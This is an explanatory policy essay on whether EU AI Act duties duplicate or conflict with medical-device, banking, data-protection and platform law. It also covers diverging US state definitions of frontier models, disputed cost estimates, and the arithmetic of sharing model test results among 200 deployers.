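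The usefulness of a second check depends mostly on its independence. Suppose one check catches 80% of faults. A second, equally good and fully independent, would catch 80% of the remaining 20%, so the two together would catch 96%. If the second examiner reruns the first one's test files, the total stays at 80% and the cost doubles. The 737 MAX went through several layers of approval, but they relied on Boeing's account of the same software.

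### Medical devices under two EU laws

If the note-taker's vendor added and advertised a feature that recommends drugs, the product would probably need a notified body's certificate under EU device law. That requirement would also make it a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and its AI Board published joint, non-binding guidance on this overlap in June 2025. Under MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), both laws apply in full, but the maker can keep a single technical file and a single quality management system, and the device's usual approval procedure covers both laws. The table compares the two laws' requirements and includes a judgement on whether the AI Act's check would find anything new.

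| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds | Anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | A system covering the whole company | Procedures for data, records and human oversight | Little, if the maker merges them |
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety, throughout the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination | Some |
| Data | Clinical data that represents the intended patients | Rules for the data that trains and tunes the model, and a search for bias | Yes |
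| Traceability | Identifying each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the system behaves | Yes |
| Human control | A design that limits mistakes by users | A design that lets a person oversee the system and step in | Some |

Most of the true duplication is therefore in paperwork and procedures, which the maker can merge. The logs and the rules on training data could reveal faults that a clinical study would miss, such as training data with very few patients over 80.

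The two laws also use some words differently. In device law, validation means showing that the finished product works for its users. In the AI Act, "validation data" is the data a developer uses to tune a model during development, and "testing data" is used for the independent check before sale. A maker's tuning results would therefore be very weak evidence of validation under device law.

Some devices fall outside this overlap. A hospital that builds a device for its own use under an exemption in device law needs no notified body, so the device is not classified as high-risk by that route. Two hospitals could use nearly identical software, one having bought it and the other having built it, and only the bought version would have gone through both sets of checks.

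### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Industry groups such as MedTech Europe wanted medical device makers to deal with AI requirements through device law alone. The European Parliament proposed this during negotiations over the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, but the final compromise left it out, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an update from the law firm Taylor Wessing. Machinery did get this treatment, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so manufacturers will have much the same duties in one law instead of two.

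For medical devices and the other products still under both laws, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets up a slower process. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. A limit may not reduce the overall level of protection, and either the Parliament or the Council can block it. This process applies something close to the test for duplication to one duty at a time. Until the Commission acts, makers have to prepare for both laws.

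Other changes deal with repeated paperwork:

- A bank that has already assessed a system's risks under data protection law can refer to that work in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires for credit scoring.
- A testing body that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can make a single application where the product law provides for one.
- The Commission must ask the EU's standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

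The best-known change delays the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. The delay postpones useful checks as well as duplicated ones, so it is not evidence of how much the two laws overlap.

The delay may last longer for some products. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its loan assistant before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A vendor might therefore put off a major improvement to avoid those requirements.

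In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would make it the main framework for devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent, as device makers had asked. Taylor Wessing expects the revision to settle the question.

### The banking comparison

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing banking and payments law. In a letter to the Commission in November 2025, it reported no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but it expected banks to need some effort to fit the two sets of rules together.

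The AI Act already reduces some of the overlap. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can meet most of the Act's quality management duty by following banking rules on internal governance. It must still meet the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. The vendor of the invented loan assistant gets no such relief, because it has no banking licence. It also can't use the Omnibus procedure for limiting duplicate duties, which covers only AI in regulated products.

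The AI Act's search for bias in the data could reveal some wrong refusals, which default figures do not show, so it passes the test for a useful second check. The existing checks on data also appear weak. The European Central Bank found that only a few firms applied data management standards effectively to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

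That finding does not prove that a second law will help. If banks neglect a rule they already have, they may neglect a similar new one too. The AI Act also normally gives enforcement for banks' credit systems to the national financial supervisor. Credit applicants would benefit if the new law made the supervisor ask different questions, but much less if the same examiners repeated the old ones.

### Duties that pull in opposite directions

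Repeating a duty in two laws wastes time, but a conflict between their duties can make it impossible to comply with both. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament by Graux, Garstka and colleagues, found that the EU's digital laws were each well targeted but together created significant complexity.

One conflict was between testing for discrimination and data protection law. A bank cannot easily tell whether its assistant refuses more applicants from an ethnic minority without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and the law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but only where the information is strictly necessary and other data would not do. The organisation must delete the information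 after correcting the bias.

Human control can also conflict with safety. Pressing a stop button on a surgical robot halfway through a cut could injure the patient. The MDCG guidance therefore advises makers of highly autonomous surgical devices not to allow intervention in critical parts of an operation if it would put the patient at risk.

The Omnibus settles some conflicts between authorities by setting a sequence for assessments. When an AI system such as Grok is part of a very large platform, the Commission starts with the risk assessment the platform has already made under the Digital Services Act. But the Commission can use information from a case under either that act or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Requiring the company's agreement protects its right to a fair defence but may force officials to request the same documents twice.

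### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois now define a frontier model in much the same way, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same figure. A developer can therefore work out once whether all three state laws cover its model.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado warns that the definitions could diverge. The article comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators who wanted to cover only a handful of models would then have a reason to change the threshold, but they might not change it together, and the EU already uses a different one.

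Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and New York and Illinois did not. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in those two states but not in California. If Illinois then added a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would need separate legal advice for each state, although the model had not changed.

A developer could meet different thresholds by following the strictest rule everywhere, so the thresholds alone would not create conflicting duties. The burden would be greater if states counted computation differently or required the same facts in different forms. Reporting deadlines already differ. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), while California allows 15 days.

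Maldonado calls the cost of covering too many models a "compliance tax". This cost rises more slowly than the number of models because a large developer writes one safety framework for the whole company, although each new frontier model does add to the transparency reports. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre develop one definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. That would keep definitions from diverging only if the federal one replaced the states' own or every state chose to adopt it.

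So far the states have moved closer together, as New York did when it adopted California's wording.

### What the cost estimates count

The Commission expected its November 2025 digital package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a figure of up to €6.055 billion in the supporting documents. Both are upper limits, and neither measures duplicated AI duties. The package also included changes to laws on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). The estimates describe the proposals, and legislators changed the AI part before adopting it.

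The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, because negative effects could outweigh the savings. It also objects that the Commission did not comprehensively assess the package's impact. The criticism is fair when applied to a delay. A bank that postpones its bias checks for 16 months saves money, but the estimate leaves out the harm to applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

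The Commission's 2021 estimate is older but gives more of its assumptions. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it put the supplier's compliance cost at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the price in total. The organisation using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures best fit a company that already has a quality management system, as a device maker must. The study behind them estimated that setting up a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

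The Center for Data Innovation used the same study in 2021 to estimate that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study, including Renda, objected that the estimate applied the extra cost to far too much AI spending. The study's 17% figure was for high-risk systems at companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

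All of these organisations have a position to defend. The Commission was promoting its own proposals, the think tank was arguing against regulation, and MedTech Europe represents companies that would have less to do under a single law. A legislator would need to know how much of the work finds faults and how much finds nothing new, but none of their figures separates the two.

### Two hundred deployers and one model

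Deployers might avoid repeated work by sharing test results. In an invented example, 200 hospitals, banks and other deployers use products built on the same model. Each spends 40 days testing the model and 15 days testing its own use of it, for a total of 200 × 55, or 11,000 days. If one organisation tests the model and shares the results, the total falls to 40 + 200 × 15, or 3,040 days, which is 72% less.

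The shared test could also be far more thorough. Spending 400 days on it instead of 40 would bring the total to only 3,400. The FDA's proposed master file would make facts about a model available in a similar way, but only to the agency's reviewers.

The saving is real only if the results for the bare model also hold for each deployer's system. The file might show that the model drops the word "not" once in 10,000 short passages. The hospital can learn little from that figure, because its note-taker processes whole consultations. The vendor may also have retrained the model, compressed it to save memory, or connected it to a database. These changes can make results worse, while a good filter can improve them. In the AlienChat case, the Shanghai court traced the fault to the instructions and safeguards around the model, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

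If the file's results do not carry over for 60 of the 200 deployers, each of those 60 has to repeat the 40 days of testing on its own system, and the total rises to 5,440 days. If they rely on the file anyway, the total stays at 3,040 days, but 2,400 days of the apparent saving are necessary tests that nobody did.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployer tests the model | 200 × (40 + 15) | 11,000 |
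| One shared file, valid for everyone | 40 + 200 × 15 | 3,040 |
| One shared file, and ten vendors each test their own product | 40 + 10 × 40 + 200 × 15 | 3,440 |
| One shared file, and 60 deployers repeat the test | 40 + 60 × 40 + 200 × 15 | 5,440 |

Testing by vendors looks like the best trade-off. If the 200 deployers buy from ten vendors, each vendor can test its finished product once, with its own instructions and filters in place. This takes only 400 days more than relying on the bare model, and it covers most of the changes that would make the file misleading. Each deployer still needs its 15 days to test its own use.

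Retesting after updates can take more work than duplicated testing. If the developer releases four versions a year and everyone retests each one, the shared file takes 160 days of work but the deployers' own tests take 12,000, more than the 11,000 days needed to test a single version without sharing. Releasing fewer updates, or identifying those too small to need retesting, would then save more work than further sharing.

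### Do rules on models lighten the load?

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an opinion piece written for Britain's Labour Party, Ritchie argues that model-level rules can reduce the total burden. If the government wants models that resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, it can ask the developers once or ask intermediaries thousands of times. Ritchie adds that intermediaries lack both the expertise and the means to do this, and compares model-level rules to requiring seat belts in every car.

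The argument is convincing for features that only the developer can change. The same reasoning applies in the sum, where 40 days of work replace 8,000. But this saves time only if the law lets deployers rely on the developer's work. Otherwise the developer's test adds 40 days to the 11,000.

On balance, the EU's rules currently add a layer of duties. The documents that model developers must supply should make vendors' own checks cheaper. But a vendor of a high-risk system must still show that the whole system meets the AI Act, and its supplier's compliance with the rules for models does not prove any part of that.

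The three American state laws would not shorten the hospital's work either, because they concern catastrophic risks. Maldonado thinks frontier laws should stay separate from laws on how people use AI, with cross-references where they help. This separation avoids duplication, but it also means that a frontier law cannot replace any of a deployer's checks.

A rule on models would reduce deployers' work if it required tests for ordinary faults, made the results available to deployers, and stated which of their own checks the results replace. Even seat belts go through two checks in Europe, one of the belt and one of the points that fix it to the car.
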